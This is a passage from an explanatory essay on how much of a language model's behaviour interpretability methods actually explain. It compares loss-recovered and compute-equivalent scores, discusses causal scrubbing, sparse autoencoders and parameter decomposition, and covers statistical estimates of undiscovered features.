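where k is a constant and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of training gets below, because text is partly unpredictable. The original model is 0.3 above the floor, and the model with the reconstruction is 0.4 above it. The ratio of their training compute is therefore (0.3/0.4)^(1/0.15), or about 0.15. Inserting the reconstruction does as much damage as taking away 85% of the model's training compute.

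| Loss with the explanation in place | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 36% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 15% |
| 2.3 | 97% | 1% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 0.006% |

The two columns differ so much because loss recovered compares the increase in loss with the gap of 10 between the original model and a broken one, while the compute figure compares it with the gap of 0.3 between the original model and the floor. The last few tenths of a unit of improvement in loss take nearly all the training compute and account for most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

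The compute figure is better for judging how much of a whole model's ability remains, but it depends on a curve that researchers often don't know well. A loss of 2.1 would correspond to 30% of the compute if the floor were 1.5 instead of 1.7, and to 7% if it were 1.8. Nanda raised this difficulty about converting losses.

For a single small component, loss recovered is more useful than the compute scale. Suppose that removing one attention head raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.005. The claim "this head does nothing" explains nothing about the head, yet it would score about 90% on the compute scale. Its loss recovered would be 0%. Loss recovered is also fine for comparing two explanations of the same part if both use the same baseline.

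### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned resampling into a general test. The researchers write a hypothesis stating which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and what information each part uses. An algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference. If the hypothesis is right, the loss stays the same.

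*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test on a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. If the name "Dursley" appears as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "urs" appears again later, an induction head raises the predicted probability of "ley". In the standard account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" is marked as following "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the token with that mark and copies it.

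The researchers picked tokens after which this kind of copying is often helpful. On these, the model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The scores are shares of that 0.053. An attention head uses three inputs: a query from the position that is looking, a key from each position it might look at, and a value that it copies. The team tested its claims about each input separately and then all together:

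| What the hypothesis allows the induction heads to use | Query | Key | Value | All three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the standard account mentions | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Also the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Also the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Also the full behaviour of several first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
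| As in the third row, but for queries, some heads count as looking only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

The last column is the product of the three separate scores, and it is within about a point of the combined score every time. This agreement isn't guaranteed, but the product shows how three claims that each look decent can together make a poor explanation.

The fourth hypothesis has the best score, 91%, but the team preferred the fifth. The fourth scores well partly because it leaves several heads running as usual without explaining what they do. In the extreme case, the hypothesis that everything matters always scores 100%, because it allows no swaps.

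Redwood Research also applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The transformer was right 99.99% of the time and had a loss of 0.0003. For the baseline, the team shuffled the answers so they no longer matched the strings, which gave a loss of 4.30. A simple hypothesis about three attention heads recovered 88% of the loss, and a refined version recovered 93%. When the team added detailed claims about how the model represents the brackets, the share recovered fell to 72%, a loss of 1.22.

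A program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share, has a loss of 0.573. On the same scale it would score 87%, which is higher than the detailed explanation's score and close to the simple one's. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model with the swaps still makes very confident predictions, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Making its predictions more cautious would probably bring its loss well below the constant program's. Still, a reader would hardly guess from "72% recovered" that the loss is worse than that of a program that doesn't read the input.

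Averaging the loss over inputs can also hide a hypothesis's errors. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that some wrong hypotheses recover the full loss because the swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others. For example, if the original model has losses of 1 and 3 on two inputs and the altered model has a loss of 2 on both, the average is unchanged and the wrong hypothesis scores 100%.

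A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" means. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but with scores such as 20% and 50%, they couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough for safety work or "so wrong as to be basically useless". The results also helped persuade the team to stop doing interpretability research for a time.

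### One attention head in GPT-2 small

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain everything that one attention head, in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, does on ordinary text. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

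The paper says that this accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. To calculate the figure, the team deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. It kept only the part of the head's output that makes the attended token less likely, and it let the head read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. It then compared the predictions with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

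D = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/P̂(v)), summed over all tokens v

where P is the full model's probability and P̂ is the altered model's. The effect explained is

1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head replaced by its average)

with both divergences averaged over a large sample of web text. The figure is therefore not a share of loss, though it works in much the same way. D is zero only when the two predictions are identical and can't be negative, so improvements on some inputs can't cancel damage on others.

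The 76.9% covers only what the head adds directly to the output, which is most of its effect on the loss. Alone, the restriction on the head's output scored 81.1% and the restriction on its attention scored 95.2%. Their product is 77.2%, close to the 76.9% for both together, so here too the errors roughly multiply. On the 1% of tokens where the head matters most, the explanation scored 88.1%.

The explanation also leaves part of the head's behaviour to the model. The head attends to the tokens it may still read exactly as much as it did before, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict precisely when or how strongly it will act. Nanda, who supervised the project, said in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that a more specific account of the attention lowered the score to between 30% and 40%. The same head is therefore 77% or about 35% explained, depending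 on how much of the mechanism the explanation has to specify.

The study also found that self-repair can make ablation baselines unreliable. When the team removed the name mover heads from the IOI circuit, the copy-suppressing heads had less to suppress, which partly compensated for the removal. These heads accounted for 39% of the model's self-repair on that task. This repair makes L_ablated too low, so the ablated part looks less important than it is, and any error in its explanation takes up a larger share of the total.

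### What autoencoders leave out

The closest real case to the 99% example is a 16-million-feature autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted its reconstruction into the residual stream about five-sixths of the way through the model. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They recommended the compute comparison because very poor explanations can score well against zero ablation.

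Bigger autoencoders do better, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found their results fitted a curve with a nonzero floor, which means some error would remain however many features they added. They suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise, or have structure that an autoencoder can't capture.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error between each activation and its reconstruction in three open models. They could predict about half of this error from the activation with a linear formula, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The predictable part probably includes many features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

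The other half looks harder to reduce. In the middle layers, its size barely changed when the autoencoders grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features per token held fixed. New autoencoders that Engels and colleagues trained on this half reconstructed it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. This half also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. Nobody knows whether it would persist in much larger autoencoders. The team shrank it by using the autoencoder outputs of earlier layers, so at least some of it has structure that researchers can find.

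Large autoencoders also mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. The average loss can therefore improve while those tokens remain the worst explained.

### Faithful replacements that nobody understands

So far, "explained" has meant only that something else can replace part of the model. An exact copy of the part would recover 100% of the loss without teaching us anything about how it works, and the error nodes in attribution graphs have much the same effect.

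Autoencoders have a less obvious version of this problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by acting as a lookup table, with a separate feature for each activation. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research tried something similar on a smaller scale with Pythia-70M, a small open language model. He sorted its activations into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than better ones, which often exceed 90%. He doesn't see this as evidence for or against autoencoders, but it does mean that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the ones the model uses.

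Bushnaq gives an example in which even a perfect reconstruction would mislead. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals by their settings on 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use the size of animals, houses or economies. An autoencoder could describe the activations perfectly as a list of animals. A circuit that reads "size" would then seem to have 1,000 small connections, one to each animal. If the autoencoder used attributes instead, the circuits for animal facts would look just as messy.

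To measure understanding, researchers have to run the model using people's explanations of its features. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small. For each feature, a program wrote an explanation as short word patterns, such as a particular phrase with a gap in it. They used the patterns to predict how active each feature would be, rebuilt the residual stream from the predictions and measured the loss. The loss was lower than with an explanation based only on pairs of neighbouring words, which is a weak baseline. The patterns were a substitute for English descriptions that took less computation, but they could capture only very simple features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had already done something similar on a smaller scale, using written descriptions to simulate single neurons.

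This test splits the damage in two:

L_explained − L_original = (L_explained − L_replaced) + (L_replaced − L_original)

L_replaced is the loss with the real feature activations, and L_explained is now the loss with activations predicted from the descriptions. The increase from the original loss to L_replaced is the autoencoder's error, and the further increase to L_explained comes from what people don't understand about the features. If the original loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.1 with the autoencoder and 2.9 with the descriptions, then eight-ninths of the total increase comes from the descriptions, and a report of only the autoencoder's score would leave it out.

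In that invented case, the descriptions recover 91% of the loss against zero ablation, but a loss of 2.9 corresponds to about 0.01% of the training compute. These figures happen to be close to Cammarata's and Hilton's. Neither used these scales, so the example doesn't explain their disagreement, but it shows that changing the scale alone can produce a gap that large.

### Replacing the whole model

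The GPT-4 autoencoder replaced the residual stream at only one layer. To follow a computation from start to finish, researchers have to replace many layers at once, and the errors build up.

In the worked example, each replaced layer raises the loss by 0.1. If these increases simply added up, replacing ten layers would bring the loss to 3.0, and the equivalent compute would fall from 15% to 0.006%. To stay at 15% with all 64 layers of a model like Qwen3-32B replaced, the average increase per layer would have to be below 0.0016. In practice, the increases may not simply add up. Errors in different layers can partly cancel, but a replacement in a late layer receives distorted inputs that it wasn't trained on, which can make its errors worse.

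Parameter decomposition avoids some of this by splitting up the model's weights instead of its activations. Researchers look for simple pieces that add up to the original weight matrices, and only a few of these pieces should matter on any one input. Bushnaq favours starting from the weights because it could reveal both the animals and the attributes in his example. He and Heimersheim co-authored an early version of the method with Lee Sharkey, according to Sharkey's podcast interview, AXRP's *41* (2025).

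*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version of the method to a language model with a loss of 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers chose which pieces to switch off. When all the pieces were switched on except a remainder trained to matter as little as possible, the decomposition recovered about 82% of the training compute.

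The 82% is far above the 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, but the models and the measures are different. The 82% is the point in the model's own training at which it first reached the same loss, which avoids having to guess a scaling law. It may be somewhat too high. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, which lowers the loss quickly, so a shorter run with its own final phase of smaller adjustments could have reached the same loss with less compute.

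The 82% is also a faithfulness score, showing that the pieces together contain most of what the model learned. The tests with pieces switched off come closer to testing understanding, because they check whether the model needs only a few pieces at a time. In the worst of these tests, the loss rose by 0.31. Researchers would still have to work out what each piece does.

Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain and connect them to ordinary ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a weight-sparse one. The researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a mixture of sparse and ordinary layers still predicts text well. If this worked for a large model, researchers could replace any layer they wanted to study with a more readable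 one. They also found that removing the few components in a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the circuit's task, even with the rest of the network intact.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. It adds that the zeros are trivially interpretable, so a large fraction of all the weights have an explanation. This is true, but counting the zeros makes the percentage of explained weights very easy to inflate. If 99 of every 100 weights are zero and people can interpret a third of the others, 99.3% of the weights are "explained". A much better test would be to keep only the explained weights and measure the loss, since counting zeros as explained would not change the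 result.

### The dispute over how much performance anyone has explained

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who had both worked on causal scrubbing, argued with Nanda about how good an explanation has to be. They pointed out that even GPT-2 small achieves most of the reduction in loss between an ablated model and GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover a large share of GPT-4's loss without explaining any of the abilities that GPT-4 has and GPT-2 lacks, which are the ones people worry about.

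Greenblatt made a ballpark estimate that if an explanation recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's gain over a simple word-frequency baseline, the resulting model is no better than GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. This fits the worked example, in which a loss of 2.1 recovers 98% of the gain from a baseline of 7.0 to 2.0 and corresponds to 15% of the compute. He concluded that explanations of large models probably need to recover about 99% of the gain.

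Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but doubted the conclusion. He expects a model to consist of many dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, which would make a score of 99% extremely hard to reach, and he thinks explaining an important part of a model can be enough. He also argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, and that an explanation might capture those things even if its overall score is low. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but said you couldn't tell from the score whether it had.

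They also disagreed about what the missing loss means. Nanda thinks some of it comes from crude ablations, which push the model into states it never normally enters. If so, the explanation may be better than its score. The other side saw no reason to assume this when the explanation could be wrong. Researchers could test this by slightly retraining the rest of the model around the explanation. If the loss then fell back to 2.0, the crude ablations would be a plausible reason for the gap. But the retrained parts might also learn to compensate for what the explanation leaves out, so this test can overrate an explanation too.

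Nanda suggested instead measuring how much of the difference in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation recovers. As someone replied, this only rescales the same number, but the new scale would help readers. If the smaller model had a loss of 3.0 in the worked example, the explanation would score 90% instead of 99%, and 0% would mean "as good as GPT-2" instead of "broken".

Bushnaq reached a similar conclusion from autoencoders. The best result he knew of was the 10% for GPT-4, and he said he would be surprised if anyone had reached even 50% on a model that wasn't tiny. He added that the same change in output probably means more of the circuits have been destroyed in a better model. GPT-4 could lose 95% of its circuits and still get most of the common tokens roughly right.

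Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, agreed that loss recovered against zero ablation gives misleadingly large numbers. But he also wanted to judge autoencoders by whether people can write explanations that specify exactly when each feature is active. An autoencoder with a slightly worse loss and much clearer features could then count as progress. Nanda thought that autoencoders can be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and that researchers should judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

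Greenblatt and Bushnaq seem to be right about the measurements. None of the scores above shows that people understand most of what makes a large model better than a small one. The 82% from parameter decomposition is an advance on the autoencoders Bushnaq criticised, but it concerns pieces that people have yet to explain. Nanda's reply addresses a different question, since a partial explanation can be useful for a particular task whatever its score. He agreed that anyone hoping to prove a model safe by listing all its features would need a score of around 99.9%.

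In the comments, one reader proposed repeatedly explaining whatever remains unexplained until the score reaches 99%. Another replied that people had tried this, but with existing methods the explanation ends up including a large fraction of the model. The score improves, though the explanation becomes too big to be much use.

### Rare abilities in a small gap

An explanation can score 99% on equivalent training compute and still miss one of the model's abilities. Suppose the model uses an ability on one token in 10,000, and the replacement destroys it, adding 5 to the loss on each of those tokens. The average loss rises from 2.0 to 2.0005. Loss recovered is 99.995%, and the equivalent compute is about 99%. If the model uses the ability on only one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.000005, and both scores round to 100%.

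Looking at individual tokens helps if the skill appears anywhere in the test text. A researcher can list the tokens whose penalty rose most and look for what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues did something like this when they broke down their score by how much the head mattered. Bushnaq suggests talking to the damaged model to find out how it has become worse, which takes little effort and could reveal problems that no average would show.

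A more demanding test measures performance only on tasks that separate strong models from weak ones. In the dialogue, Nanda's critics proposed adding an explanation derived from a large model to a small one, then checking whether the small model could do a task it previously could not. The small model already handles grammar and common words, so the test measures only how much of the large model's additional ability the explanation captures.

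Greenblatt also mentioned a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 solved about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 20%. If GPT-4 still solved 40% with an explanation in place of its own computation, the explanation would preserve two-thirds of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. He said this would impress him, but he expected it to be about as hard as recovering 98% of the loss on web text, because writing a working program uses so much of the model at once.

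## Estimating how much has not been found

Some of a model's abilities are too rare to affect an average score, and there may be others that nobody has noticed. We have a complete list of a model's neurons but not of its features or behaviours, so we must estimate how many features and behaviours there are before we can say what share of them we understand.

### Looking for concepts from a known list

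The simplest approach is to check the features found against an existing list of concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They checked whether the autoencoders had features for concepts such as London boroughs and chemical elements.

The researchers looked for a concept by giving the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five features most active on the last token. The model wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. The description "mid-20th-century physicists" would fail, but "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

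Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model clearly has information about the others, so a list of this autoencoder's features is an incomplete list of the information in the model.

Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often people write about it. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 one-word names in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that come up often almost always had a feature, while those that rarely come up did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, but many of their features were "dead", meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. With D live features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it made up slightly less than 1/D of the text:

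| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Rough frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that people mention once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

The rule can produce very different percentages depending on the weights. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. If a model used a billion concepts with these frequencies, a dictionary of the 10 million most common would contain only 1% of the concepts but cover 78% of the times the model uses a concept.

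Tests like this can prove that a dictionary is incomplete, but they can't show what share of all concepts it contains. The lists they use include only things people have named, and a model may use concepts that nobody has named. A missing feature also doesn't always mean missing information. A dictionary without a feature for New York City could still represent it by combining the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York State".

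Researchers disagree about whether a model even has a definite total number of features. As dictionaries grow, one feature often splits into several. The smallest of three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that no dictionary gives a complete list of basic units, because larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack, and a second autoencoder can break their features down further. If so, the total depends on how finely a researcher divides the features.

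Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of a definite set of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. On their theory, dictionaries of increasing size uncover the same "atoms", starting with the most common. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes.

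They also tested lists with several levels, such as places and species. Broad features sometimes disappeared as the dictionary grew, then came back at even larger sizes. Every level was best represented at one of the two largest sizes. This is good evidence that splitting doesn't simply replace broad features with narrow ones. But the results may not carry over to chatbots, because embedding models don't write text and the theory requires each dictionary to have a suitable number of active features per input.

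### Estimating the unseen from things seen once

Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species they have missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher and two colleagues did this from the number of species that turned up only a few times. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted later applied the idea to Shakespeare, treating his works as a sample of the words he knew. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his works.

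The best-known formula is the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (items drawn)

For example, researchers might trace 1,000 randomly drawn predictions, sort them by mechanism and find that 300 mechanisms appear only once. Even if they fully explained every mechanism in the sample, the next prediction would still have about a 30% chance of using one they hadn't seen.

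The formula works whether there are a thousand kinds or a billion. A kind with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected chance of drawing an unseen kind next is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. The same kind appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, is therefore Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is larger than the first sum by at most 1/n.

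*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 1,000 predictions, this is 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true chance is between 14% and 46%. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points would take about 10,000 predictions. The usual error is probably much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of kinds.

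The 30% is weighted by how often the model uses each mechanism. A researcher can instead estimate the number of unseen mechanisms with the statistician Anne Chao's formula, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of mechanisms seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If the sample contains 500 mechanisms, with 300 seen once and 100 seen twice, the formula gives 300²/200, or 450 unseen mechanisms, so the sample contains 500 of an estimated 950, or 53%. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, points out that it gives the minimum expected number of unseen kinds. The 53% is therefore an upper limit.

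All these results depend on how the researchers sort the predictions. If they treat each of the 1,000 predictions as a separate mechanism, the estimated chance of finding a new one is 100%, but if they group them all under "predicts text", the estimate is zero. Researchers have no agreed way to tell one mechanism from two, as the attempts to count circuits showed.

The draws also have to be independent. The 1996 thesis *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the Good–Turing estimate on word sequences, found it inaccurate and suggested that this was because language is "clumpy". A text that contains one chess move usually contains many. If researchers draw several tokens from it, a rare chess mechanism will appear several times and no longer count as seen once, so the estimate will be too low. This is another reason to draw each prediction from a different document.

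### Estimates for what models know and how they fail

Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing or capture–recapture estimate for the features or circuits inside a language model. But researchers have begun to apply these methods, borrowed from ecology and linguistics, to what models write and do.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked each of nine models for 20 mathematical theorems, repeating the same request 30,000 times, and kept only answers they could find in reference works. They then used a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many theorems each model would name if asked 100 times as often. GPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total (1,189 against 1,064).

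Some of their other results suggest that the method can't reliably extrapolate that far. In a second count, they included lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items as well as theorems, which can only increase the true total. Yet the estimate fell from 241 to 203 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 515 to 478 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Estimating all the features in a model would probably require extrapolating much further beyond the sample.

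Predicting only the next item is safer. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that an AI coding agent's next session would contain a new kind of failure. They used about 5,000 real sessions and sorted the failures an AI judge had identified in them into 538 categories. The true chance of a new kind fell slowly from about 15% to below 10% as more sessions were examined. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance was below 10%. Tracing that many predictions by hand, at one to two hours each, would take about 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

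Their method has two advantages for a survey of mechanisms. Testers can check the result after every session and stop once it is low enough, whereas the Good–Turing guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen beforehand. The method also works without a fixed list of categories. A developer can count a failure as new if existing fixes would not prevent it. Researchers could count a prediction as new if none of their existing explanations accounts for it, without deciding how many mechanisms the model has. But as Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge, a low chance of meeting something new does not limit how harmful it might be.

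### Comparing two dictionaries of the same model

Capture–recapture is another method from ecology. A biologist catches 1,000 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then catches another 1,000 and finds that 300 have marks. The second catch contains 30% of the marked fish, so it presumably contains 30% of all the fish, and the lake has about 3,333. In general,

estimated total = n₁n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both. Researchers use the same reasoning for people. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a more elaborate version to deaths in the Gaza conflict, where no single list is complete.

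Two autoencoders could serve as the two catches. If each finds 1,000 concepts and they share 300, the formula gives the same total of 3,333. Together they have found 1,700 different concepts, or 51% of the total.

Real autoencoders do overlap about this much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions score 1, and directions at right angles score 0.) The formula then gives these totals:

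| Model | Features per autoencoder | Shared | Estimated total | Share found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | 437,000 | 51% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | 78,000 | 66% |

The last two columns are calculated here from the overlap. Paulo and Belrose's other results show that the second row is badly wrong. They trained nine autoencoders on Pythia. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any given autoencoder, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, of one autoencoder's features would be missing from all eight others. About 35% were actually missing. The nine autoencoders therefore have about 103,000 features that each appear in only one of them, which is more than the estimated total.

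#### Why common concepts make coverage look too high

The formula assumes that every concept is equally easy to find. In practice, both autoencoders find the common concepts, and this increases their overlap without showing that they have found many of the rare ones. In this invented example, each autoencoder again finds 1,000 concepts, and they share 300:

| Concepts | Real number | Found by each | Found by both |
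|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Rare | 11,250 | 750 | 50 |
| All | 11,500 | 1,000 | 300 |

The formula still estimates 3,333 concepts in total and 51% coverage, but the pair has found only 1,700 of the 11,500 concepts, or 15%.

The bias is easy to derive. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the first and second autoencoders find a particular concept. With N concepts, the expected overlap is N times the average of p₁p₂, which equals

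N × (average p₁ × average p₂ + covariance of p₁ and p₂)

The formula assumes that the covariance is zero. When both autoencoders tend to find the same concepts, the covariance is positive, so the overlap is larger than it would be under that assumption and the estimated total is too low.

Researchers can measure how often a feature fires, so they could reduce this bias by estimating each frequency band separately. In the example, the formula correctly gives 250 for the common concepts and 750²/50, or 11,250, for the rare ones. With real data, frequencies would still vary somewhat within each band.

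Separate bands don't help with concepts that neither autoencoder could ever find, such as any that a model doesn't represent as directions. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) note the same limit in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where they use capture–recapture to estimate how many useful prompt fragments they have missed. Their estimate covers only fragments that their search methods could eventually produce.

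#### Unmatched features that may not be new concepts

Errors in matching can push the estimate the other way. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer.

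The features in this last group rarely matched individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. The autoencoders may therefore have found the same structure and divided it differently. If so, many unmatched features aren't additional concepts, and counting them as additional overestimates the total.

The overlap also depends on how long the autoencoders train. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 for a match. Dictionaries of 16,384 features had an overlap of 19.8% after training on about 200 million activations, but 0.0037% after many passes over only 12,288 activations. Capture–recapture would give a total of about 83,000 features in the first case and 440 million in the second.

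Estimates based on overlap could therefore be much too low or much too high, and the size of the overlap doesn't show which. Features that appear in only some training runs seem to matter less for ordinary predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many. An autoencoder's coverage is therefore probably better when features are weighted by their effect than when each counts equally. This helps little in a safety audit, because the features behind a rare failure could easily be among those that most runs miss.

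Overlap is more useful for checking the features themselves. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Requiring a feature to reappear in other runs would remove many that have convincing descriptions but don't reflect anything the model learned.

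### Grouping predictions automatically

For behaviours, researchers can try to build the missing list by having a program sort a model's predictions into groups. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, did this with gradients. The gradient for a token lists how much its penalty would change with a small change to each of the model's parameters. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses similar machinery to predict them. For gradients g₁ and g₂, the similarity is

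g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Michaud and colleagues calculated this for every pair among 10,000 tokens and used a standard algorithm to group the tokens. Many of the groups made sense to people, even though nobody had specified what the algorithm should look for.

Michaud and colleagues chose the number of groups, 400, so it can't be used to estimate how many behaviours the model has. They also used only tokens that the model correctly predicted with a probability above 90%, which leaves out nearly everything that is difficult for it to predict. The method also puts each token in a single group, as if the model used only one skill to predict it. They say this assumption is probably unrealistic. The question about Dallas, for example, involves at least two skills.

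In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues automatically produced thousands of feature circuits for behaviours that a program had found. This removes much of the bias that comes from researchers choosing behaviours they expect to explain. But nobody knows how many behaviours the program missed, so we can't calculate what share of the model's behaviour these circuits cover.

The theory behind the gradient method suggests that the list of behaviours could be extremely long. In this theory, models learn separate skills, called quanta, roughly in order of usefulness. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the theory as also holding that how often a model uses each skill follows a power law. If a model uses the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−α), and researchers explain the n most common skills, the share of uses left unexplained is roughly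 proportional to n^(−α). To halve that share, researchers have to explain 2^(1/α) times as many skills, which is 4 times as many if α is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1. If the theory is right, researchers could explain most of what a model does on ordinary text and still have nearly all of its skills left to explain.

### Predictions that simple rules can match

A final approach ignores the model's internals and measures how many of its predictions match simple rules. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules based on how often short sequences of tokens occur in the training data. For example, a rule predicts "eros" after the tokens "rh", "in" and "oc", because the word almost always continues that way. The model's most likely token matched the best-fitting rule's for roughly two-thirds of predictions on Wikipedia and nearly four-fifths on a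 collection of simple children's stories.

These percentages are high partly because Nguyen picked the best-fitting rule for each prediction after seeing the model's prediction. A larger set of rules is more likely to contain one that agrees, and agreement did fall when Nguyen used smaller sets. A fairer test of understanding would require a way to choose the rule before seeing the model's prediction.

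Even a rule that matched the model's predictions perfectly wouldn't show how the model makes them. A model could predict "eros" by storing that sequence of tokens, by copying the word from an earlier sentence, or by working out from the story that the animal is a rhinoceros. All three produce the same output, so we can't use the rule to determine which one happened. We also can't use it to predict what would happen if a researcher suppressed the model's rhinoceros features.

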